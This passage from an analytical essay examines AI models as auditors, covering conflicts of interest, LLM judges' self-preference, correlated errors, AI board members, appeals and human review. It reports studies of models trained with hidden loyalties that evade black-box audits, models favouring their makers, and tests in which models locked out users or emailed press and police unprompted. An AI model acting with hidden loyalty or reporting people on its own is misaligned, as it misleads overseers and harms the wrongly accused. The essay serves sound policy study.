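They also cite evidence that the problem extends beyond one firm. Garages that had more services to sell were more likely to pass cars that did not meet emissions standards, and drivers avoided garages that had failed their cars. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before.

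AI suppliers could easily end up in Andersen's position. A bank might pay a developer $20 million a year for customer service software and $200,000 for an annual audit by the same developer's model. The developer would have a strong reason not to upset the bank's management. Desai raises a related concern about firms that help design an AI developer's safety controls and later assess them. A simple rule would bar a supplier from auditing any organisation that buys much else from it, although this may exclude most of the best models, since large companies often buy from several developers.

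Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the law added a check without removing the original conflict of interest. Some evidence suggests that the inspections help. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies.

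The act also requires the partner in charge of an audit to change periodically. The evidence on rotation is mixed, because a new partner is less attached to the client but also knows less about it. Rotating AI auditors would lose less of this knowledge, because a new model could read the whole archive. But the regulator would first have to measure the new model's error rates.

The PCAOB's funding resembles the central pool in Gujarat. Of the board's $362.1 million budget for 2026, $306.0 million comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, brokers and dealers, so no company can punish the board by refusing to pay (SEC, 2026). But the SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, which it cut by 9.4% that year. The new chairman spent forty years at EY, one of the firms the board inspects (SEC, 2026). Such experience is useful to an inspector, but it is also a common route to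 capture, in which an auditor or regulator comes to serve the organisations it examines.

Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities* (2026) reports that the board's chairman supports considering automation and AI for inspections of accounting firms. If the inspectors and the firms use the same model, the inspectors could miss errors that the model made in an audit.

### When the audited companies make the best auditors

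A regulator that wants to use an AI model to audit an AI developer will have trouble finding one that is both highly capable and free of conflicts of interest. The developer's own model may be among the most capable, but the developer trained it. A rival's model may be equally capable, but the rival would benefit from a damaging report. A model built by a university or the regulator itself would raise fewer such concerns but would probably be less capable.

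How serious the first conflict is depends on whether models favour their makers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated

D = (average rank from the other seven models) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

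Rank 1 is best, so a positive D means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model doesn't get a high D just because it writes good answers. D averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Revealing the authors' names reduced the effect slightly, so hiding them doesn't solve the problem.

Using a different model from the same developer may not help either. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open-weight models, with no model judging its own text. Judges supported models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families did. Familiarity may explain much of this difference. Text from their own family was easier for judges to predict, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

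Other results are less consistent. Of 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three showed neither bias. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI did not rate their own company's code more favourably. Some older studies also exaggerated the bias, because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers to a weak model's, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out.

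These results may still matter for an auditor, even though its job is to read records, not rank medical answers. Developers' staff can use their own company's models to write code, minutes and reports. An auditor from the same model family would then read the kind of text most familiar to it. The same could happen at a bank or think tank that writes its reports with one developer's model and uses that model as its auditor.

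A more direct danger is that a model protects its maker's reputation. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how far models played down controversies about their own makers. Grok 4.20, from xAI, had a partiality score of 0.183, about six times GPT-5.5's 0.031, while Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no partiality. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a social media post and estimated the chance that language models would lead by 2035 to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities across most tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic than when it tagged other companies. GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google.

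Since the bias varies so much, a regulator should measure it for each model and each kind of audit. The regulator could swap the name of the model's maker for a rival's in invented records. That would reveal a bias toward the name but not a bias toward familiar writing, so the regulator would also need to have other models judge the same records, as Ansari and colleagues did.

The regulator could also have the audited developer's model and a rival's read the same records in a sealed environment, with a person examining every disagreement. The models would have opposing conflicts of interest, so if both reported a violation, the developer could hardly blame the rival's bias. Both models might still miss a violation for the same reason.

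### Hidden loyalties and government evaluators

Someone who trains an auditor could also give it a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to secretly advance the interests of a person or organisation. Questioning the models mostly failed to expose this loyalty, while checking the training data worked better. A supplier should therefore have to open its training data to someone whom the audited organisation and the relying party both trust.

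Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that American government agencies are badly placed to check the models that their own government uses. All the bodies now positioned to test advanced models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president or the head of their own department.

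The executive branch also has a lot of influence over developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. Other departments grant export licences for chips and can bring competition cases. A developer might therefore bias a model before any official asks, hoping to win a contract or get a faster approval.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create a technical team with legal authority to test government models and report to Congress and, where possible, the public. Until then, independent researchers could test the commercial versions, which many officials also use. These tests might miss a loyalty that exists only in a government version.

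The argument rests on incentives, and Dillingham and colleagues don't identify a model with such a loyalty. Their solution is also weaker when the president's party controls Congress, because its leaders may be equally reluctant to look. The team would be more independent if the minority party could also order a test. By the same reasoning, if an AI auditor compares a ministry's public claims with its files, the model shouldn't come from that ministry or another department that answers to the same minister.

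### Five auditors and a shared mistake

Using several auditors from different suppliers reduces the influence of any one of them. It can also reduce errors, but only if the auditors don't all make the same ones.

Suppose five AI auditors each miss 10% of violations, and a violation counts as found if at least three report it. If their misses are independent, the chance that a majority misses a violation is

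10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five auditors miss it.

If half of each auditor's misses have a shared cause, such as a type of document that they all misread, all five auditors miss the same 5% of violations. Each auditor misses 10% in total, so each also misses about 5.3% of the remaining violations independently, and a majority misses only 0.14% of those. Overall, the majority misses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0014, or about 5.1%. With four more auditors, the majority would miss 0.09% of violations if all misses were independent, but still about 5% if half were shared.

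This is correlated failure, in which several auditors make the same error for the same reason. A common way to measure its effect is to calculate how many independent auditors would provide as much information as the actual group:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of auditors and ρ is the average correlation between two auditors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In the shared-cause example, ρ is about 0.47, so the five auditors are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

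Real models can be at least this similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had less correlated errors (0.21) and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, but they were much less accurate.

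A majority vote of models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. On one dataset, the majority was right 77.7% of the time and the best single judge 84.2%. On another, the judges were wrong in about 9% of the cases where all nine agreed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models on legal questions was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

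Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but so do more accurate models, whoever made them. In Hossain and colleagues' newer test, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three of Google's models. Using rival suppliers still protects against deliberate favouritism, since three of the five would have to collude to change a verdict, but shared errors could change one without any collusion.

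None of these studies involved an audit, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. Kohli, for example, counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people about what a sentence meant. The correlation among auditors reading company records could be higher or lower.

Testers can measure how much auditors' misses overlap by planting violations and recording which ones every auditor misses, as well as each auditor's miss rate. In a test with 1,000 planted violations, five independent auditors that each miss 10% would be expected to miss 0.01 violations in common, so almost certainly none. If a shared cause made all five miss the same 5% of violations, they would miss about 50 in common, and the testers could read those cases to identify the cause.

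Adding an auditor that works differently may help. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A vote among only the three leading models from different companies was more accurate, at 93.3%, so more independent evidence doesn't guarantee the most accurate vote. A regulator could also have weaker models select cases for a person to review instead of voting. Ordinary programs and human auditors are also good additions because they are less likely to share a language model's mistakes.

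### Who audits the auditor

Whoever checks an auditor may need checking too. Extra layers of checking need not add much work. If each layer re-examines a random 20% of the work of the layer below, as in Gujarat, and each case takes the same effort, even an endless series of layers would add only 25% to the original work (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 and so on). It is harder to decide whom to trust at the end of the chain.

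| Who checks the AI auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness | Where the chain ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public inspectors | Legal powers and no fee from the audited organisation | Weak incentive to expose their own government | Legislators, courts and voters |
| Licensed private auditors | Staff and experience | They may want to please clients | The licensing body and the government that appoints it |
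| The audited organisations, inspecting one another | Each wants to catch the other cheating | They may agree to be lenient | Each side's freedom to leave the agreement |
| Auditors from rival countries or firms | Opposed interests make collusion harder | Shared errors and fear of spying | A vote among the rivals, or deadlock |
| Human reviewers who test the system without seeing secrets | Thorough testing with little risk of leaks | Tests may not resemble real records | The reviewers' judgement and the maker of the secure chips |

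Governments already divide this work between public and private auditors in other dangerous industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit systems, most of them American. Public bodies were more involved where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help design audits, collect evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors.

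Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced AI that need inside access to models. Private auditors under public supervision could handle most audits of governance and security. Under this arrangement, a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees. Their comparison describes how governments divide auditing between public and private bodies but doesn't measure which division catches more violations, so it only moderately supports copying those divisions.

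Arms control has the longest record of rivals inspecting one another. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, analyses 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements. In two-country agreements, the countries inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among more countries, they did so under 53% of the mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty inspected under 26% and an existing outside body under the other 21%.

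Mutual inspection becomes impractical as the number of parties grows. Two developers inspecting each other require two inspections, but ten would require 90. A shared inspectorate would need only ten. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

Shared inspectorates also ran nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which follow an accusation of cheating, though they ran only 21% of all mechanisms. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that countries tend not to request such inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. For AI, they propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no country has to make the accusation.

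These figures show which arrangements countries accepted, but not whether those arrangements detected cheating. Nuclear powers also had reason to fear each other's missiles, whereas two AI developers might both prefer a loose reading of their safety promises and overlook each other's breaches. The public, which bears much of the risk, would have no inspector of its own. Chennery and colleagues suggest starting with governments inspecting AI developers one at a time, but this wouldn't be mutual because the developers couldn't inspect the government.

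Public and international inspectorates will also struggle to hire people who understand AI systems. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI could do some of the inspectors' work, but the inspectorates would still need people who could tell when it was wrong.

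Human reviewers could do much of their checking before an audit begins. They would read the auditor's instructions and training data, then run seeded tests and tests for favouritism. Attestation would show that the version they approved was the one that read the secret files. The reviewers would not need to see those files themselves, so a developer could accept reviewers chosen by its regulator or even by a rival.

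If the reviewers publish the tests they have finished using, other researchers can repeat them and expose a careless or dishonest review. But nobody outside the sealed environment can tell whether the auditor handled an unfamiliar kind of file correctly. To check that, at least one person whom both sides agree to trust would have to go inside and review a random sample of the auditor's real cases.

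## What the auditor may do with its findings, and who answers for them

Even an accurate and independent AI auditor can do harm, or no good, depending on what people let it do with its findings. The table lists six powers it could be given, from least to most authority.

| Power | What a mistake costs | Who can reverse it | Who usually answers in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a human auditor | Wasted hours, or an important file that nobody opens | The human auditor, before reporting | The audit firm or official who signs |
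| Flag items for review | Reviewers' time, and suspicion of innocent staff | The reviewer | The organisation that acts on the flag |
| Report to the board | A wrongly blamed manager, or false comfort for directors | The board, after hearing from management | The directors, who now know of the problem |
| Report outside the organisation | Investigations, lost business and a damaged name | Nobody, completely | Whoever runs the auditor or authorised the report |
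| Block an action | Delay, which can be dangerous in an emergency | Anyone with authority to lift the block | The organisation or regulator that granted the power |
| Vote or decide | A bad decision on which others may already have relied | A later vote, or a court | The human directors or officials |

The harm from an AI overseer's mistakes doesn't rise steadily with its authority. Suppose an overseer wrongly pauses a training run on 5,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. If an engineer lifts the pause after three hours, the mistake has cost $30,000. Designers can also make a block lapse after 24 hours unless a named person renews it. A false accusation costs nothing to send to a newspaper, but no one can recall it. Still, an overseer that blocked a security fix during an attack could do more damage than most false reports, so its designers should exempt emergencies from blocking.

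An AI system can't pay damages or lose a licence, so the last column always names people or organisations. After the chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a customer about refunds, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed in 2024 and made the airline pay.

A report to the board also changes the directors' legal position, because directors who consciously ignore a warning can breach their duty to monitor the company. Some may prefer an auditor that warns them rarely or vaguely, so the auditor should keep a dated copy of every report in storage the board can't edit.

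### AI systems in the boardroom

International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, gave an AI system called Aiden Insight a seat on its board as a non-voting observer, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. The system follows live discussions, identifies themes and offers data and proposals, according to the lawyer Ospanov (2025) in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*. Aletihad's *International Holding Company unveils next-gen AI observer* (2025) reports that IHC introduced a second version in May 2025, which runs on the company's premises. The directors can ignore bad advice from the observer, and they remain responsible for the vote.

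Many company laws don't allow an AI system to serve as a director. Delaware's statute requires every director to be a human being. British law lets a company serve as a director if at least one other director is human, but an AI system is neither a human being nor a company.

Kazakhstan has the same rule as Delaware, but in 2025 its government put an AI system on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, a state holding company with $96 billion in assets. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced the system, SKAI, as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008.

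The country's financial regulator objected. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports that the regulator told an association of minority shareholders that only a natural person may be a director of any joint-stock company, including a state-owned one. The regulator added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal and fiduciary responsibility. A fiduciary has a legal duty to put the company's interests first, and a human director who breaks that duty can lose money and their position.

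Samruk-Kazyna had argued that a special law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov answers that the law governs who elects directors, not who is eligible. SKAI also can't sign a ballot when the board votes by post, and a person who signs for it may break the rule that directors must not delegate their functions. A shareholder or dissenting director might then challenge the board's decision in court, and such decisions include large share sales and borrowing. Ospanov advises investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision. People who deal with the fund could therefore lose money because of SKAI's seat even if SKAI never makes a mistake.

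The fund kept SKAI on its list of directors after the regulator's reply became public. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its report on 2025, counts SKAI as one of eight members, including one who joined in April 2026, three months after that. It does not count SKAI as one of the four independent directors, although the fund had told the stock exchange that SKAI was independent.

SKAI's votes made little difference. By January 2026 it had taken part in six meetings with three to seven items each, so it had voted 18 to 42 times. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) quotes a manager at the fund as saying that SKAI voted "for" on practically every item, as did the other directors. The proposals may all have been good, or SKAI may have learned the board's habits from 17 years of its decisions. The fund could find out by giving SKAI invented proposals with serious flaws and counting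 how many it opposed.

On 11 November 2026, anti-corruption officers detained the fund's chief executive, who had sat on the board with SKAI. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that President Tokayev has since alleged widespread corruption at the fund going back to earlier managements. The allegations remain unproven, and the law prevents investigators from disclosing more, according to Trend's *Kazakhstan detains heads of Samruk-Kazyna and KTZ over corruption suspicions* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether SKAI missed anything. But any director who reads only what management submits is unlikely to learn of a bribe, so an AI system looking for corruption would gain more from access to payments and messages than from a board vote.

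### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. Five months after the appointment it was still technically a chatbot, and an IT expert told Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that there was no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. In August 2026 the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Although Diella has the highest title of any system discussed here, its known work involves less power than the lowest level in the table.

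The opposition challenged the appointment in the Constitutional Court, arguing that only real people may hold government office and that an algorithm can't answer to citizens, as Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* reports. The court rejected the case on 8 October 2026, mostly on the grounds that it had no jurisdiction and that the 39 lawmakers had no standing. The ruling left the appointment in force without deciding that an AI system may be a minister. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the judges also said the use of AI can't create or transfer public powers, responsibility or accountability. They found that the case didn't concern a constitutional office-holder. Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026) adds that they regarded Diella as a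 structure for which the prime minister is responsible.

Meanwhile, AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, had come under investigation. It manages the state's IT systems and reports directly to the prime minister. In December 2025 a court put its director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. A court has ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. IntelliNews, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August that prosecutors had charged the two officials but that none of the accused had been indicted. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK* later said that the former director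 was still reporting to prosecutors under a court order.

The Diella case shows how easily the people being audited can end up controlling the auditor. If Diella had been checking tenders in 2025, the agency accused of rigging its own tenders would have controlled Diella's software, data and instructions. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and nobody has alleged that the system took part in the scheme, so the case provides no evidence about whether AI can detect rigged tenders.

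### Reports to the authorities or the press

An audit agreement can name an outside recipient, such as a regulator, so the organisation knows where a report may go. This is different from an AI system deciding for itself to contact the police or a journalist.

Anthropic described this behaviour in the system card, or safety report, published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In tests, when the model saw users doing something seriously wrong, could run commands on a computer, and had been told to "act boldly" or something similar, it frequently locked the users out of their systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic thought this might be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

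*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, November 2025) reports tests of several developers' models on staged misconduct. How often the models reported it to outsiders varied widely between model families. The rate rose substantially when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the model had a more complex task or more obvious alternatives to reporting. Whether such a model reports a company therefore depends partly on factors unrelated to the company's guilt, such as the wording of the model's instructions.

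In October 2025, Anthropic tested models with Petri, a tool in which one AI system examines another, and found that some tried to report companies for conduct that the test had made plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models might be responding to the narrative pattern of a whistleblowing story more than to the harm. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asked the model to basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. It said that the model's judgement was not good enough yet, that mistakes could be serious, and that society had no arrangements for handling such reports.

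The best argument for allowing these reports is that an organisation's leaders may be the wrongdoers. A report to the board is useless if the board is hiding the problem. Employees who know about it may fear losing their jobs, a risk an AI system doesn't face. At the Post Office, reporting the Horizon errors early to someone outside could have spared many innocent people.

The main argument against letting an AI auditor report companies to the authorities is the number of false accusations it could make. A human whistleblower usually reports one employer, often after years of working there. If one model read 10 million business files a day and wrongly reported one in a million, it would make ten false accusations a day. Each could start an investigation or frighten away customers, and the authorities might begin to ignore true reports. A rival could also trigger a false report by planting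 forged documents where the model would read them. Laws that protect whistleblowers from retaliation were written for people and provide no remedy for a company that a machine has wrongly accused.

American law already has a procedure for accountants that avoids most of these problems. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, it works like this:

1. An auditor who learns of a probable illegal act tells management and makes sure the board's audit committee knows.
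2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and the company doesn't deal with it properly, the auditor reports this to the full board.
3. The board has one business day to inform the SEC.
4. If the auditor doesn't receive proof that the board has done so, it must give the SEC its report within another business day, even if it also resigns.

The law protects the accounting firm from private lawsuits over what it says in such a report. An agreement with an AI auditor could copy these steps and have a person outside the organisation check the evidence before anything goes to the regulator. The agreement could also name an emergency contact for cases where lives are at risk within hours. These provisions would deal with a corrupt board without letting a model decide whom to contact. Given the results with clean water and sugar, an AI auditor should not contact anyone the agreement doesn't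 name.

### Appeals inside the box

A wrong finding does less harm if the accused organisation can answer it before anyone else acts. The auditor-in-a-box prototype, which runs an agreed plan on a sealed machine, includes an appeals process:

1. The box flags a possible breach, and the organisation has a fixed period in which to appeal.
2. The organisation submits exonerating evidence or proposes a fresh question of the same kind, whose answer should show that the flag was a mistake.
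3. The model judges the appeal inside the box, under instructions that both sides have signed. The organisation can't use the appeal to smuggle out data, and the other side can't use it to widen the search.
4. The box records the attempt in a public ledger from which nobody can delete entries. If the appeal succeeds, the model adds a few words of explanation, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." The ledger also lists failed appeals and rejected questions.

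Suppose the box flags a developer because the inputs to a reward function contain sentences from a model's written reasoning. The developer replies that the model had repeated those sentences in its final answer, which the reward function is allowed to read. It proposes asking the box whether any sentences from the reasoning remain once the final answers are removed. If the box finds none, the developer has cleared itself without showing anyone the files.

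The ledger is meant to expose an organisation that keeps changing its appeal slightly until one version succeeds. Suppose an innocent organisation has an 80% chance of winning each appeal, a guilty one has a 5% chance, and each attempt is independent. The innocent organisation then has a 0.8% chance of losing three in a row, compared with 86% for the guilty one. But attempts are often not independent. An innocent organisation that has lost an important log may lose every appeal for that reason and look guilty.

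An organisation can also cheat without leaving evidence in the ledger by rehearsing its appeal on its own copy of the open-weight model. The ledger will then show a single successful appeal, as it would for an innocent organisation. This would be harder if the model that hears the appeal were chosen at random after the organisation had submitted it.

### Whether the innocent can always clear themselves

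A party accused by a false finding may not have the evidence that would clear it, even if that evidence exists. The prototype's designers argue that when a finding is false, exonerating evidence always exists somewhere, and that the accused party will have it if and only if the finding is false. But a right to submit evidence, without a right to search the files of Fujitsu and the Post Office, would have done little for the people who ran Post Office branches.

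Sometimes the evidence no longer exists, for example when nobody saved the settings of a training job. If the finding is a judgement, such as that a meeting was too short to count as a safety review, both sides may agree on all the facts and still disagree about the finding. A guilty party may also be able to forge the evidence it needs.

Appeals can still remove many false alarms. In an earlier example, an auditor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produced 100 false alarms and 19 true findings. If innocent parties win 80% of their appeals and guilty ones win 10%, about 20 false findings and 17 true ones remain, so the share of findings that are true rises from 16% to 46%. The designers also suggest that an appeals process makes a more sensitive auditor safe. But if the auditor raised 1,000 false alarms instead of 100, about 200 would remain after appeal, and only 8% of the remaining findings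 would be true. Appeals should have a third possible result, "unresolved", so that an organisation with missing records doesn't automatically count as guilty.

Forethought proposes a right of rebuttal for public institutions, and its separate sketch of AI arbitration describes an appeal process with three stages. A small fee pays for a deeper automated review, a larger one brings in human auditors, and the dispute can finally go to court. The human stage matters because a second AI review may repeat the first one's mistake. Fees discourage endless appeals, but a large AI developer would hardly notice a fee that a small think tank couldn't afford. Refunding the fee to anyone who wins would help.

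A similar procedure could apply to governments. In September 2025, President Trump proposed an AI system to verify the treaty that bans biological weapons. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* recommends using such a system only to produce leads for human analysts. A country would receive notice of a concern, the reasoning behind it and time to reply in writing before any formal consultation. The essay also warns that the system could flag open countries more often because it has more of their data. Of the 113 countries that submitted reports under the treaty, 74 kept them restricted. Companies could face the same problem, since a developer that publishes detailed safety reports gives an auditor more to question than one that publishes almost nothing. A regulator should therefore not treat the number of findings or appeals as a measure of misconduct.

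### What a human signature adds

Most of these designs have a person review the auditor's findings before anything serious happens. This gives the public someone to hold responsible, but it prevents mistakes only if the reviewer notices them.

People often fail to notice when an automated aid makes a mistake. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some with only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it 65% of the time, although the instruments showed it was wrong.

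Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's wrong suggestions. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

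Reviewers can judge a system's output better when they have other information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied an American child-welfare hotline whose software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score because of a technical fault. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and the family's records. A person who reviews an AI auditor's findings should have the original documents and be able to question the people involved, because someone who sees only the auditor's summary has little to compare it with.

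Reviewers also need time. Someone who signs 400 findings in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The reviewer takes the blame for a system they had little control over, while the people who designed the process and set the workload avoid it. Responsibility should therefore extend to the managers who decide how many findings each person must review.

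The EU's data protection rules restrict decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. An AI auditor's finding about a named manager might fall under the same rule if the employer dismisses people mainly because of such findings, even if a person signs the dismissal.

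In the United States, Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care, but it describes that expert as a "person", so a board that relies directly on an AI auditor may not be protected. The board would be safer if an accounting firm or another accountable body adopted the findings as its own. Anyone harmed by a mistake would then also have somebody to sue.

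An organisation can measure how much its reviewers add by slipping known false findings in among the ones they review. If the reviewers approve 40 out of 50, they stop only a fifth of the auditor's false findings. The auditor may officially only flag items, but in practice it is close to deciding, so the organisation should require the same accuracy from it as from a system that acts alone.

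## What could go wrong if the auditor worked

An AI auditor could do harm even if it made almost no mistakes, nobody could talk it out of a correct finding, and a responsible person read every report. An accurate auditor is useful to whoever chooses its questions, whatever their purpose, and the people whose records it reads will behave differently.

### Searching the staff's messages

In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to find employees who leaked information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when the press publishes an article about the company's internal affairs, the security team gives the text to the system, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system looks for files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had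 access to them. The report relied on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

A search like this is powerful because it can combine clues. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and an article contains three facts, each known to 200 of them. If knowing one fact didn't make an employee more likely to know the others, the chance that a given employee knew all three would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so anyone who did would stand out. Colleagues on the same team usually see the same files, so the actual list of suspects would be longer. The search would identify an employee who warned the public about a danger that managers were hiding as easily as one who sold trade secrets.

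If managers can choose an AI auditor's questions, a system meant to check them can report on their critics instead. The auditor needs much the same access as the AI tools some managers already use to learn what their staff are saying. Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations* reports that Benioff asks the company's Slackbot what employees are upset about, and that Walmart, Delta and Starbucks have used an AI firm called Aware to analyse staff messages. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, warns that such monitoring has a chilling effect on what people say at work.

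Experiments suggest that people resent monitoring by a machine more than monitoring by a person. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), university students thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or a supposed AI system watched. Those under AI monitoring criticised the monitoring more and performed worse. In a larger experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre, and those who imagined AI monitoring felt less free and more inclined to resist. The effect was weaker when the stated purpose was to help workers improve. An auditor that looks for violations can't honestly claim that purpose, although it could promise not to judge anyone's everyday performance.

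Monitoring may cause some misconduct. Fortune (2022) describes research on 200 American employees in which those who knew about electronic monitoring were more likely to act against their own moral standards. The researchers concluded that monitored people shift responsibility for their conduct to whoever is watching. *The connected workplace*, a review of research on work surveillance, describes a cycle in which employees evade monitoring and managers then use the evasion to justify more monitoring.

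An auditor's most serious loss would be its human informants. Suppose employees report 40% of an organisation's violations, and an AI auditor can find 30% from the records. If the two are independent, together they find 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%. But if fear of a search cuts the employees' share to 10%, the total falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%, which is less than the 40% that employees would report without an AI auditor. Nobody has measured how far an AI auditor would discourage informants, so this example shows only that the loss could outweigh the gain.

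An auditor could also make life easier for informants. In *Who Gets Stitches*, Sommerfeldt (2021) asked people to imagine working in a small landscaping team where somebody had reported a colleague's misconduct. Participants who didn't know who had made the report were less willing to cooperate with all the remaining members, including the one who had reported nothing. If an AI auditor regularly found such misconduct in the records, employees would have less reason to suspect one another of informing, provided they believed it never passed on an informant's name.

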